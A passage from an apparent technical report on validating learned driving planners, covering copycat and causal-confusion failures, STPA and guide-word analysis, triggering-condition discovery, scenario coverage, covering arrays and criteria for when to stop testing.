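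A planner can also amplify perception noise that is within specification. Suppose the specification allows an error of 0.3 m in a pedestrian's position, and the object list places a pedestrian waiting at the kerb slightly inside the lane in one frame and slightly outside it in the next. A planner that brakes, releases and brakes again is behaving inconsistently on similar inputs, which is Patel and colleagues' second type of failure. Testing perception alone doesn't reveal this failure because the position errors are within specification, and testing the planner with exact positions doesn't reveal it because the noise is absent.

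The two remaining weaknesses, causal confusion and states that the planner reaches through its own errors, come from the way planners learn.

### How a planner learns the wrong cue

Causal confusion begins with two things that occur together in the training data. Suppose nearly all pedestrians in the recordings cross at marked crossings. A planner that brakes for the stripes on the road then matches the expert almost as well as one that brakes for people, so training does little to favor braking for people. The failure appears when stripes and pedestrians no longer occur together, so the triggering condition is a person who crosses where there are no stripes. The swerve at traffic cones that Gerstenecker and colleagues found in PlanT 2.0 has the same structure.

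One particularly well-documented cue is the planner's own past motion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains how planners come to rely on it. A single camera image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving, so developers give the planner a short history of images. That history also reveals what the expert was doing a moment ago. Expert actions change little from one moment to the next, so a planner can score well by repeating the last one. The paper's hypothesis is that copying arises when the expert's actions are both strongly correlated over time and easy for the planner to recover from its inputs.

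Training does little to discourage a planner from copying the previous action, as an invented example shows. Over 100 seconds of driving, sampled ten times a second, the expert holds a steady speed, brakes once at a constant rate for a pedestrian, and then waits. A planner that always repeated the previous acceleration would be wrong on 2 of the 1,000 samples, at the start and end of the braking. Its average error would be tiny, but one of the two mistakes would be failing to start braking for the pedestrian.

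On the road, copying past motion also reinforces itself. As the vehicle approaches the van at a steady 40 km/h, its history shows steady driving, so the planner outputs more steady driving. When the pedestrian appears, the planner repeats the old speed, and the next history again shows a vehicle that is not braking. After a stop, the same copying can keep the vehicle from setting off again. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that this is called both the copycat problem and the inertia problem, and classes it as a kind of causal confusion.

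Copying also makes benchmark scores misleading. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) cites a finding that a simple network using the vehicle's own status, such as its speed, can outscore much more complex planners. To expose copying, the paper's benchmark gives a planner the same history with different destinations. A planner that just continues its past motion will do much the same whichever destination it receives. A planner trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning adapted better than one trained with imitation alone. The benchmark varies the destination but not the hazards, so a planner could score well and still respond late to a pedestrian.

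Researchers have tried several remedies. The 2020 work uses adversarial training to make the network ignore the previous action, and the 2022 work limits what the network can extract from the history. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an earlier remedy in which the network also had to predict the vehicle's speed during training.

This mechanism suggests looking for scenarios that require a sudden change of speed after a long steady stretch. A planner that has been cruising may fail to brake for a pedestrian it would have handled safely if it had already been slowing for a junction. Running the scenario with both approaches, at the same speed when the pedestrian appears, gives a first indication of whether the planner is copying its past motion. A causal audit, which removes road users from the input one at a time, can show whether the plan depended on the pedestrian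 at all.

### Errors that carry the planner into unfamiliar states

In a planner trained on expert driving, one small error can lead to larger ones, which is called compounding error. Experts rarely drive badly, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover. If the planner passes a row of parked cars slightly too close, its next input shows a view that the expert seldom had, so its next output is less reliable and may take the vehicle closer still.

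A simple calculation shows how fast it can grow. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step while the planner is in familiar situations, and let T be the number of steps. If the planner recovers from every error at once, it makes εT errors on average. In the worst case it never recovers, so an error at step t also spoils every step after it. Adding this up over all steps gives roughly

ε · T² / 2

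bad steps. With ε = 0.001 and ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second, the planner makes 0.1 errors on average if it always recovers, and about 5 if it never does. Real planners lie somewhere between these cases. The calculation explains why a low error rate on recorded data does not guarantee good driving. One remedy, a training procedure called DAgger, lets the learner drive and asks the expert for the right action in the states it reaches.

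This kind of drift is especially awkward at the parked van because the planner's earlier error makes the triggering condition worse. A vehicle that has moved closer to the van sees less of the pavement behind it, so the pedestrian becomes visible later.

Compounding error is also hard to fit into the standard's model, which treats a triggering condition as part of the scenario, whereas the scenario and the planner together produce the unfamiliar state. Testers can address this by recording whatever started the drift, such as a worn lane marking, as the triggering condition, and by running further tests that begin with the vehicle already out of position. Replaying recorded drives will not reveal these failures, because the recorded vehicle never left the expert's path.

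### Unsafe control actions and guide words

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, is a method for finding the conditions that trigger planning failures before anyone has seen them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how STPA models a system's controllers, actuators, sensors, people and surroundings, and then looks for unsafe control actions. A control action is a command such as "brake", and it is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular context.

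In the van example, the controller is the planner and the control action is "reduce speed". The analyst next chooses context variables, and three are enough here: whether a parked vehicle hides the pavement, whether a pedestrian is visible, and whether the vehicle is travelling faster than 34 km/h, the highest speed from which it can stop within 12 m. Each variable has two values, which makes eight contexts. Leveson's original method has four guide phrases: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for the wrong duration. Applying each phrase to each context gives the analyst 32 cases to check.

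One of them yields this unsafe control action:

*The planner reduces speed too late when a parked vehicle hides the pavement, a pedestrian has become visible beside it, and the vehicle is travelling at 34 km/h or less.*

At that speed the vehicle could still have stopped for a pedestrian 12 m ahead, so the delay alone explains the collision. The analyst then asks what could cause the delay. Perception may add the pedestrian to the object list several frames late. The planner may be copying its earlier speed. Or it may act as if the pedestrian will wait at the edge of the van, because most pedestrians in the training data did. Each possible cause suggests a condition to test, and the last suggests a pedestrian who walks out without hesitating.

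In another of the 32 cases, the planner stays above 34 km/h beside a hidden pavement with nobody in view. The analyst can derive the requirement on approach speed from this case before any collision has happened.

STPA suits learned planners because its first steps treat the controller as a black box. The search for causes is harder because it depends on what analysts can imagine about a network they cannot interpret. STPA also gives no probabilities.

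Guide-word analysis, known in the process industries as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applies a similar idea to the planner's inputs. The analyst takes each field of the object list and applies words such as "no", "late", "more" and "other than". For the pedestrian, "no" means that the entry is missing, "more" that its speed is too high, and "other than" that its class is wrong. "Late" might mean that the entry arrives 0.3 s after the pedestrian becomes visible, by which time a car at 34 km/h has travelled 2.8 m. The analysis produces a list of disturbances that a simulator can inject one by one, which is the most direct way to find noise that the planner amplifies. It reveals little about failures caused by conflicting rules or interactions, because every input may be correct in those cases.

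### What a full list looks like

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, carried out such an analysis for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They studied a generic highway chauffeur, a system that drives on motorways while the driver remains ready to take over on request. They first examined the known limitations of each component and then used STPA to find more. They identified 59 "triggering events" (the older term for triggering conditions) from system limitations and 22 from foreseeable misuse and driver-interface problems.

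| Source of the limitation | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Camera | 10 |
| Radar | 6 |
| GPS and maps | 4 |
| Lane and road models | 11 |
| Sensor fusion and object tracking | 13 |
| Vehicle's own state and position | 4 |
| Free-space estimate | 2 |
| Estimate of the driver's intention | 3 |
| Path planning | 2 |
| System as a whole | 4 |
| Driver interface | 12 |
| Driver's recognition, judgement and actions | 10 |

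Only two entries concern the path planner. In one, the planner uses an incorrect model of the vehicle's own motion. In the other, a trajectory becomes unviable partway through a manoeuvre, for instance because a car in the target lane brakes during a lane change. There are so few entries partly because the system studied had a conventional planner and only two manoeuvres. A learned urban planner needs many more planner entries, covering the weaknesses described above.

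Many of the entries also would not count as triggering conditions under the 2022 standard. "The lane model algorithm may incorrectly determine the edges of features" describes a system error, which a tester cannot arrange on a road. Becker and colleagues include an appendix that supplies much of what is missing by linking the entries to scenario variables. It marks which variables could directly cause the event and which would only make it more challenging. For example, it lists a parked vehicle among the direct causes of an obstructed camera view.

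Becker and colleagues present the list as an illustration, not a complete set, and they ran no simulations or tests. Other developers can mainly use the procedure and the scenario variables, which include a pedestrian darting out and a person in dark clothing.

### Logs and disengagements

Recorded driving can reveal some conditions that analysts would not think of. Safety experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues named accident reconstruction and lessons from existing systems among their sources. They also said that when a road test reveals a new type of scenario, engineers simulate variations of it.

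Engineers can start with disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. The record alone doesn't establish whether the planner would have failed, because the driver may have intervened a second before it would have braked. Engineers therefore have to rebuild the situation in a simulator and let the planner continue. They can also search the logs for hard braking, abrupt changes of plan, and moments when the planner's trajectory differed sharply from a human driver's.

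Driving logs contain real conditions and their surroundings, but only those the fleet has encountered. If the planner fails to brake enough for an emerging pedestrian once per 200,000 km, which is the accepted rate, a small test fleet could easily record no such failures.

### A Bayesian network that points to missing conditions

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, combine expert judgement with recorded data. They built the method for perception and tested it on a lidar system that sometimes missed objects.

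A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Two experts drew the first version, in which weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion (another object hides part of the target) and truncation (part of the target lies outside the sensor's view) all led directly or indirectly to a missed object. The probabilities came from counting how often each outcome occurred under each combination of causes in 80% of the data.

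The remaining 20% served as a test. For each object, Adee and colleagues looked up how probable the actual outcome was according to the network. They then calculated a p-value, which is roughly the share of training cases with an outcome at least as improbable. If a scene S contains N(S) objects, and N_α(S) of them have a p-value of at most α, the method flags the scene when

N_α(S) > α · N(S)

with α set at 5%. A flagged scene contains more surprises than the network predicts, perhaps because the network lacks a relevant condition. The experts inspect the scene and suggest one. Adee and colleagues add it to the network, learn the tables again and count the flagged scenes. If the count falls, the suggestion passes the statistical test, but the experts still decide whether to accept it.

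The data came from four lidar sensors on the roof of a car driven mostly on European motorways. The paper reports about 20,000 instances, although its counts for motorway and urban driving add up to about 200,000. In the run that flagged the most scenes for missed objects, the experts could suggest a new condition for 33 of the 62 scenes. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, in 20 cases each. In eight cases they found errors in the data labels, so some of what looked like new conditions came from mislabelled data.

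| Change to the network | Effect examined | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add motorway or urban setting | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
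| Remove truncation | Missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for traffic density is plausible, since vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. The drop in flagged scenes shows that including density improves the network's predictions, but not that density causes missed objects. Adee and colleagues concede that an unrecorded third variable could explain the result. They also accept that some scenes may be flagged by chance, and let the experts dismiss them. The urban result is of little use here because only 863 of the roughly 200,000 data points came from urban roads.

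Applying the method to planning would mean replacing "missed object" with an outcome such as "brakes more than 0.5 s after the pedestrian becomes visible". The causes could include the distance at which the pedestrian appears and how long the vehicle has been travelling steadily. Such failures are rare in road data, so most cases would have to come from simulation. The vehicle's speed also depends on earlier plans and affects later ones. Because a Bayesian network allows no loops, the analyst would need separate variables for each time step.

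*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) argues that Bayesian networks have difficulty with complex, interrelated conditions, and proposes fuzzy logic as an alternative. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) keep Bayesian networks but make them explicitly causal. Neither approach removes the limit that Adee describes in a thesis on the method, which is that nobody can completely rule out conditions they know nothing about in open traffic.

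### When perception and planning are one network

Most of these methods assign a failure to a component at some point. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, did so for the emergency brake of a small robot vehicle. They divided the function into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation, and asked the developers where each condition would take effect. Snow belongs to sensing because it adds false points to the lidar data, and a wet road belongs to actuation because it lengthens the braking distance. Abbaspour and colleagues similarly use cause trees, which split a hazard into causes until each one matches a class of scenarios and a measurable target.

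An end-to-end planner has no boundary between perception and planning at which to assign a failure to one or the other. If it also outputs a list of detected objects, an analyst can check whether the list included the pedestrian. Even if it did, the part of the network that computes the trajectory may not have used that information. A missing entry is also inconclusive, because the trajectory may draw on image features that the detection output does not reflect.

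To narrow the possible causes, the analyst might repeat the scenario at dusk with the pedestrian in bright clothing. If the planner now brakes in time, the cause may have been poor visibility, or the planner may have learned to slow down for roadworks, where workers also wear bright clothing. A second experiment could remove the van, so that the pedestrian stands in full view before walking out. If the planner brakes in time in both experiments, the failure required both low contrast and a late appearance, and calling it a perception failure or a planning failure would be arbitrary.

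The developer can still record the triggering condition by describing the scenario and the resulting trajectory without naming a component. The remedy is less certain, however, because the developer has to add training data that cover the combination of dusk and late appearance, then test whether the retrained network handles it. Guide-word analysis is also harder without an object list, which is the most convenient place to apply a deviation such as delaying a single entry.

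### Writing down a condition that can be tested

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues enter each condition in a worksheet with numerical limits. For example, they define "heavy snow" as visibility below 0.5 km and precipitation above 5 mm per hour. Other columns give the cause, the consequence for the vehicle, the intended reaction and whether the actual behaviour deviates from it. In the first round, the team adds one condition at a time, which makes causes easier to identify but misses interactions between conditions.

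For the parked van, an entry could read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | City street, daylight, dry road; a van parked at the kerb hides the pavement behind it |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian walks from behind the van into the vehicle's path and first becomes visible 12 m ahead of the vehicle |
| Start of the test | Well before the van, at a steady 40 km/h, with the planner in control |
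| Suspected insufficiency | The planner keeps nearly its old speed for too long after the pedestrian enters its input |
| Intended reaction | 34 km/h or less when the pedestrian appears, then braking at 6 m/s² within 0.5 s |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle does not slow down enough to stop before reaching the pedestrian |

The tester should record the vehicle's speed when the pedestrian appears separately from the planner's reaction time, because different faults can cause nearly identical collisions. A planner that approaches too fast, at 40 km/h, and reacts in 0.5 s hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. One that approaches at 34 km/h but brakes too late, reacting in 0.8 s, hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

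The entry "a pedestrian suddenly appears near a parked vehicle" doesn't specify how far ahead the pedestrian appears. One tester might choose 20 m. A planner that takes 0.8 s to react would then stop from 40 km/h in 19.2 m and pass, despite its slow reaction. Another tester might choose 6 m, where even a planner that meets both requirements can hit the pedestrian. Both testers have tested the condition as written, but neither has learned whether the suspected insufficiency exists. An entry such as "the planner notices the pedestrian too late" is worse, because it describes the failure and gives the tester nothing to set up.

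A condition can also be too narrow. If the developer tests only a van at 12 m, a retrained planner may pass that case and still fail beside a lorry at 14 m. Becker and colleagues found that the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 gave no clear guidance on how detailed a condition should be. One of its examples was heavy woollen coats, which can affect ultrasonic sensors, while others were much more general. An expert from one organisation told them that it writes triggering events at both levels. Here the general entry would cover any parked object that hides the pavement, at a range of distances, and the van at 12 m would be one concrete test under it.

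## Building the scenario set and measuring its coverage

The worksheet entry for the parked van describes one test. The planner will also encounter lorries, dusk and people who run, so the developer has to decide which of these situations to test. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, explains that nobody can run every scenario that may occur, and presents extensive virtual testing as the answer. Simulation makes each test cheaper, but the developer still runs only a small part of what is possible. Coverage measures express that part as a fraction of a defined whole.

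### From a description to a test

Engineers usually write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle into the automated vehicle's path". A logical scenario turns the description into parameters and gives each one a range or set of values, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario has one chosen value for each parameter.

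The German research project PEGASUS helped establish scenario-based validation. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the project introduced its method because testing by distance driven is impractical. ISO has since published a series of standards on such methods. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, ISO 34502 describes the overall safety evaluation process, ISO 34503 covers how to describe an ODD, and ISO 34504 covers how to categorize scenarios. Under ISO 34502, evaluators look for critical scenarios among the things that can disturb perception, surrounding traffic or vehicle control. ISO 21448 uses the term "use case" for a group of related scenarios described in the abstract rather than listed individually.

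The ODD and the list of triggering conditions supply the parameters, which test designers call factors. The van example could become this logical scenario:

| Factor | Four values |
|---|---|
| Vehicle's speed at the start of the run | 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h |
| Distance ahead at which the pedestrian appears | 6, 12, 18, 24 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1, 1.5, 2, 3 m/s |
| Pedestrian's movement | Keeps walking; pauses, then walks; stops in the lane; turns back |
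| Sideways gap between the vehicle and the parked vehicle | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 m |
| Parked vehicle | Car, van, lorry, bus |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, dusk, night with street lamps |
| Steady driving before the pedestrian appears | 2, 5, 10, 20 s |

The lighting and speed range come from the ODD. The steady driving comes from the analysis of planners that copy their own past motion. The pause comes from the suspicion that the planner predicts pedestrians will wait at the edge of the van.

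Eight factors with four values each make 4⁸ = 65,536 concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, they would take one simulator running in real time about 23 days, which a company with many computers could manage. But four values are too few to represent a distance or a speed finely. Ten values per factor would make 100 million combinations, which would take about 95 years to simulate, and this covers only one of the hundreds of logical scenarios that a planner for urban driving needs.

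### Ranges from recorded traffic, and scenario databases

Experts can choose the ranges by judgement, but recorded traffic is a better basis where enough of it exists. A program searches the recordings for every time a pedestrian emerged beside a parked vehicle, measures the speeds and distances, and fits a distribution to them. Betschinske and colleagues describe such an approach, in which the parameters reflect an estimate of how often the system will encounter them.

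The factors also depend on one another. If drivers slow down when they have to pass close to a van, a program that draws speed and gap independently will generate fast, close passes more often than they occur in real traffic, although each is still a legitimate test. The recordings are also biased. A car's sensors register a pedestrian only once the pedestrian is visible, and the distance at that moment depends on where the driver had positioned the car. Cameras mounted above the street can show the pedestrian's whole path, including the part behind the van.

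Randomly sampling routes covers road layouts poorly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of roundabouts, which random routes are unlikely to cover sufficiently. Developers can instead extract common layouts from recordings or combine elements from a formal model of the road environment. To cover the movements of other road users, they can cluster recorded trajectories and pick tests from each cluster.

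Scenario databases store the results of such work for reuse. For *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one expert from each of nine companies in six countries described how they test automated driving. Their scenarios came from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, road data and synthetic generation. Song and colleagues recommend storing each scenario with its source, ODD, criticality, realism, expected behaviour and purpose, so that a tester can tell what a pass is evidence of.

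The interviewees doubted that existing databases capture the variety of real traffic, and one of them noted that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic. A large database can also be unbalanced. If it contains 5,000 motorway cut-ins but only 12 scenarios with pedestrians behind vans, its size is little evidence that it covers what a planner will face in a city.

### Counting single values and conditions

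The simplest measure, coverage of ODD attributes, counts the values that appear in at least one test. For a single factor d, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, define it as

Cov_d = (allowed values of d that occurred in the tests) / (all allowed values of d)

The logical scenario has eight factors with four values each, or 32 values in total. Four tests can cover all of them if the first uses the first value of every factor, the second uses the second value, and so on. The developer could then report 100% coverage after two minutes of simulation. The measure is useful for finding gaps, such as a test set with no night driving, but it doesn't show whether the planner was tested on a particular combination, such as a lorry at night.

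Coverage of triggering conditions is the share of the developer's listed conditions that at least one test has brought about. It is more informative than a count of weather types because it connects the tests to the analysis under clause 7. However, a single easy test can cover a loosely worded entry. Conditions missing from the list also don't lower the score, so a developer with a short list can easily get high coverage.

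Developers can measure other kinds of coverage in the same way. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, of situations inside and outside the vehicle, and of requirements. Developers can also record how often each situation has occurred, which shows which values only one test has covered.

### Covering pairs and triples

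Many failures need two or more conditions together, such as dusk and a late appearance. Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, therefore counts combinations of values from t factors at a time:

t-way coverage = (combinations of t values that occurred in the tests) / (all combinations of t values)

For pairs, t is 2. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 448. The four tests that covered every individual value include 4 × 28 = 112 of these combinations, so their pairwise coverage is only 25%.

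A covering array is a table of tests in which, for every set of t factors, each combination of their values occurs at least once. The mathematician Charles Colbourn gives a lower bound of vᵗ tests, where v is the number of values per factor. With four values per factor, for example, any two factors have 16 pairs of values. Each test contains only one of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. Covering all the triples for three factors takes at least 64.

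No table of 16 tests exists for eight factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists exact minimums of 19 tests for six four-valued factors and 21 for seven. Eight factors require at least as many tests as seven, and mathematicians have constructed a table with 22 tests for eight, so the minimum is 21 or 22.

| What the tests must cover | Number of combinations | Simple lower bound | Smallest known array |
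|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 32 | 4 tests | 4 tests |
| Pairs | 448 | 16 tests | 22 tests |
| Triples | 3,584 | 64 tests | 88 tests |
| All eight factors together | 65,536 | 65,536 tests | 65,536 tests |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers ready-made covering arrays, produced by a program called IPOG-F, in its *Covering Array Tables*. Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, counts 21,964 arrays in this library and warns that some are substantially larger than the best known. NIST gives the example of an array that uses nine tests to cover the triples of four two-valued factors, where eight would be enough. The library's array for the van may therefore contain more than 22 tests, but a few extra runs in simulation add very little work. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, works on making the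 smaller arrays available.

Running 22 tests instead of all 65,536 guarantees coverage only of pairs of values. Any three factors have 64 combinations of values, and 22 tests can include at most 22 of them, about a third. If the planner fails only when the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead, at dusk, after 20 s of steady driving, the pairwise set will probably miss the failure. The 88 tests for triples would include that combination, but they are not guaranteed to catch a failure that needs four conditions.

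A test can also contain a combination but be too easy for the planner to fail. A vehicle that starts at 20 km/h and doesn't speed up can stop in 5.4 m if it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², so it passes at every distance in the table. If the only test that combines a lorry with dusk starts at 20 km/h, that pair counts as covered, although the test could hardly have revealed a problem. A developer can make this less likely by leaving out values that make a test trivial, or by requiring each pair to occur at several speeds.

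Patel and colleagues mention a method that creates driving scenarios by combining combinatorial testing with parameter sampling, and note that it depends on expert knowledge and on how the developer divides up the parameters. Coverage can be calculated exactly only after someone has decided, for example, to treat 12 m and 14 m as the same value and 18 m as a different one.

### Continuous parameters and exposure

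Parameter-space coverage is meant to avoid fixed values by measuring how much of a continuous space lies near a tested point. The result depends heavily on what counts as near, a choice that doesn't change what the planner does. If each test represents 10% of the range of each of eight parameters, it covers 0.1⁸ of the space, or one hundred-millionth, and no feasible number of tests would cover a noticeable share. If each test represents half of every range, it covers about 0.4%, and 256 well-placed tests cover everything. Betschinske and colleagues describe the trade-off for intervals, where fine ones require more test cases and effort, and coarse ones cover less of the parameter space.

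Exposure-weighted coverage counts each part of the scenario space in proportion to how often it occurs in real driving. In an invented example, 60% of emerging pedestrians appear about 24 m ahead, 30% at 18 m, 8% at 12 m and 2% at 6 m. Tests at 24 m and 18 m then cover half of the distances but 90% of the exposure. The weighting sensibly directs effort towards common situations and, unlike an unweighted count, links coverage to the rate of harm.

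Measuring coverage by exposure also gives the least weight to the distances at which stopping is hardest. If pedestrians emerge beside parked vehicles once per 1,000 km, the uncovered 10% amounts to one case per 10,000 km. The accepted rate of hazardous behaviour in the van example is one per 200,000 km, so the planner could exceed it by failing in more than one in 20 of the untested cases. Coverage of 90% by exposure may therefore be far too low, and the developer has to compare the rate of uncovered cases with the acceptance criterion before deciding whether the coverage is sufficient.

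Estimates of exposure also depend on how the data are collected. Betschinske and colleagues warn that collecting more data does not guarantee full coverage if the collection method is inadequate. If a fleet never drives on market day, its data cannot be used to estimate how many people step out between the vans then, however many kilometres it records.

### Activity inside the network

Software engineers have long measured which parts of a program their tests execute. *SafePlanner* (2026) does this for the planning module of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Its tests executed 83.63% of the functions and 63.22% of the decisions (points where the program chooses between branches). These figures exclude unreachable code, code that only a different configuration would activate, and scenarios outside the study's scope. Most of the missed decisions dealt with edge cases such as failed initialisation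 and system errors. Others belonged to a "creep" stage, which the tests never reached because the vehicle's parameters always exceeded a threshold.

A neural network executes nearly the same operations for every input, so code coverage would reach almost 100% with the first test. Neuron coverage instead measures the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test. A finer version, activation coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into intervals and counts how many of these the tests reached.

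These measures need no scenario model, so they might reveal that a test set exercises the network in only a few ways. However, nobody can say what most neurons stand for. The engineers could tell from the uncovered branch in Apollo which manoeuvre they had not tested, but an inactive neuron suggests no particular scenario. A high score is equally hard to interpret. A planner that brakes for the stripes of a crossing instead of for people may activate every neuron during ordinary driving, and the score would not reveal its mistake. Combinations of neurons also matter, and there are far too many to cover. Neuron coverage may help a developer compare two test sets, but it is a weak basis for a safety claim.

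### Requested tests and tests that happened

In closed-loop simulation the planner influences the scenario, so the test that happens may differ from the one the tester requested. Suppose the tester asks for a pedestrian to appear from behind a van 12 m ahead. A planner that moves away from the van may have a clear view of the pedestrian from 16 m. The test is valid, but it doesn't cover the 12 m case. A retrained planner may take another path, so the developer has to recalculate coverage for every version.

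The discrepancy grows when a generative model produces the surroundings. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night produces a daytime scene with only vehicles. They therefore distinguish three kinds of coverage. Requested coverage counts the conditions the tester asked for, realised coverage counts those that occurred, and valid coverage counts those that occurred after excluding implausible runs, duplicates and failures caused by the simulator. If the tester requests all 448 pairs in the van example and 400 occur, 360 of them in valid runs, realised coverage is 89% and valid coverage is 80%.

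They tested this accounting on DriveArena, a closed-loop simulator that uses a generative model, with two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. The first campaign made 360 requests, varying the prompt and the length of the run. Of these, 304 produced everything requested and 56 produced only part of it. Of a further 80 requests on other routes, 74 were complete. A team that reported only its requests would have overstated what the first campaign produced, since about one request in six fell short. These figures come from one simulator, and other generators may do better or worse.

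Cui and colleagues also combine single-value and pairwise coverage into one number:

Cov = α · Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair

The weights w_d add up to 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between individual-value coverage and pair coverage. The four tests that cover every individual value and 25% of the pairs score 62.5% with α = 0.5 and 92.5% with α = 0.9. Such a score is hard to interpret if it is published without its weights. It is safer to report the parts separately, as Cui and colleagues do with realised coverage, valid coverage and the number of distinct failures.

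### Missing factors and gaps between tests

Running all 65,536 combinations would still not test a person backing out from behind the van while pulling a trolley, because the scenario model has no factor for what pedestrians carry or which way they face. Adding such a factor with four values raises the number of combinations to 262,144. With the planner and tests unchanged, coverage of all combinations falls from 100% to 25%, and pairwise coverage falls from 100% to 83%. Coverage measures how much of the scenario model has been tested, and finding what the model omits requires methods that go beyond it, such as the search for unknown scenarios.

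A learned planner can also fail between two values that it passed. With a fixed reaction time and fixed braking, a planner that can stop within 12 m can also stop within 15 m. The reaction time of a learned planner is itself a result of training and can change with the distance. Suppose the vehicle approaches at 30 km/h. The planner reacts in 0.5 s to a pedestrian 12 m ahead but takes 1.2 s when the pedestrian is 15 m away or more, perhaps because most of the distant pedestrians in its training data waited. Braking at 6 m/s², it behaves as follows:

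- At 12 m it needs 10.0 m to stop, and passes.
- At 18 m it needs 15.8 m, and passes.
- At 15 m it also needs 15.8 m, and hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

Testing every metre from 6 to 24 m would reveal this failure, but it would take 19 values for one factor instead of four. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports on eight autopilots and finds that a vehicle which passes a critical test will not, in general, also pass less critical ones. Developers therefore cannot infer the results for untested values from the hardest case, though they might for brakes or a steering rod.

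### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

There is little direct evidence on whether test sets with higher coverage find more failures. A proper experiment would run several test sets of the same size but different coverage on one planner, then count the distinct failures each one finds. The sets must be the same size because a larger set tends to both cover more and find more failures. *SafePlanner* reports its coverage and the faults it found in Apollo, including four configuration and design errors that it patched. A single campaign like this shows that a test set with 63% decision coverage can find real faults, but not that one with 80% would have found more.

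*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) mathematically compares tests spread equally over all logical scenarios, as a coverage target encourages, with tests that follow the mix of situations in normal driving. In its simplest case, the planner can fail in only one logical scenario.

Suppose 10,000 tests are divided equally among 100 logical scenarios, one of which is dangerous, so that each scenario gets 100 tests. If the dangerous scenario makes up 0.1% of normal driving, testing by mileage would reach it only about 10 times, a tenth as often as equal allocation. If it makes up 5%, testing by mileage would reach it about 500 times, five times as often as equal allocation. This comparison assumes that a test within the dangerous scenario is equally likely to expose the failure under both methods.

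The calculation favours scenario-based testing for the emerging-pedestrian scenario, which is rare per kilometre. But it does not justify equal coverage in general, and a developer who suspects a weakness should put more tests there. Search methods take this further by using earlier results to choose the next test.

### When testers stop

Song and colleagues asked their interviewees how they decide that they have tested enough. Some used coverage and performance measures, and one compared the results with requirements the team had set before the campaign. Two described stopping at data saturation, when the team has collected enough driving data and the vehicle still behaves as expected over the accumulated distance. One of these two interviewees' companies releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. Others mentioned certification, engineering experience where the boundary is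 unclear, and limits of time and money. None of the nine interviewees, who came from nine companies, reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. This is notable, although so small a sample, seven of whom the researchers found through existing contacts, cannot represent the industry.

Cui and colleagues propose a more formal rule. A team may stop testing when, over a recent window of runs, valid coverage has hardly grown and few new types of failure have appeared. The uncertainty about the failure probability must also be small, the share of simulator errors must be low, and every required condition must have been tested. The result depends heavily on the tolerances and window length, which the team chooses. For example, if a new type of failure appears once in 100 runs on average, a window of 20 runs has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of containing none.

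Each rule can be satisfied without much being learned about the planner:

| Stopping rule | How a team can game it |
|---|---|
| Coverage has reached a target | Use wide intervals, leave out awkward factors, or count requested tests |
| No new failures have appeared | Repeat similar tests, or group different failures under one type |
| The planner meets all requirements | Write requirements that it already meets |
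| The fleet has reached its mileage | Drive easy routes at quiet times |
| The planner passes certification tests | Tune it to the published scenarios |
| Experienced engineers are satisfied | Ask those who are responsible for the deadline |
| The budget has run out | Set a small budget |

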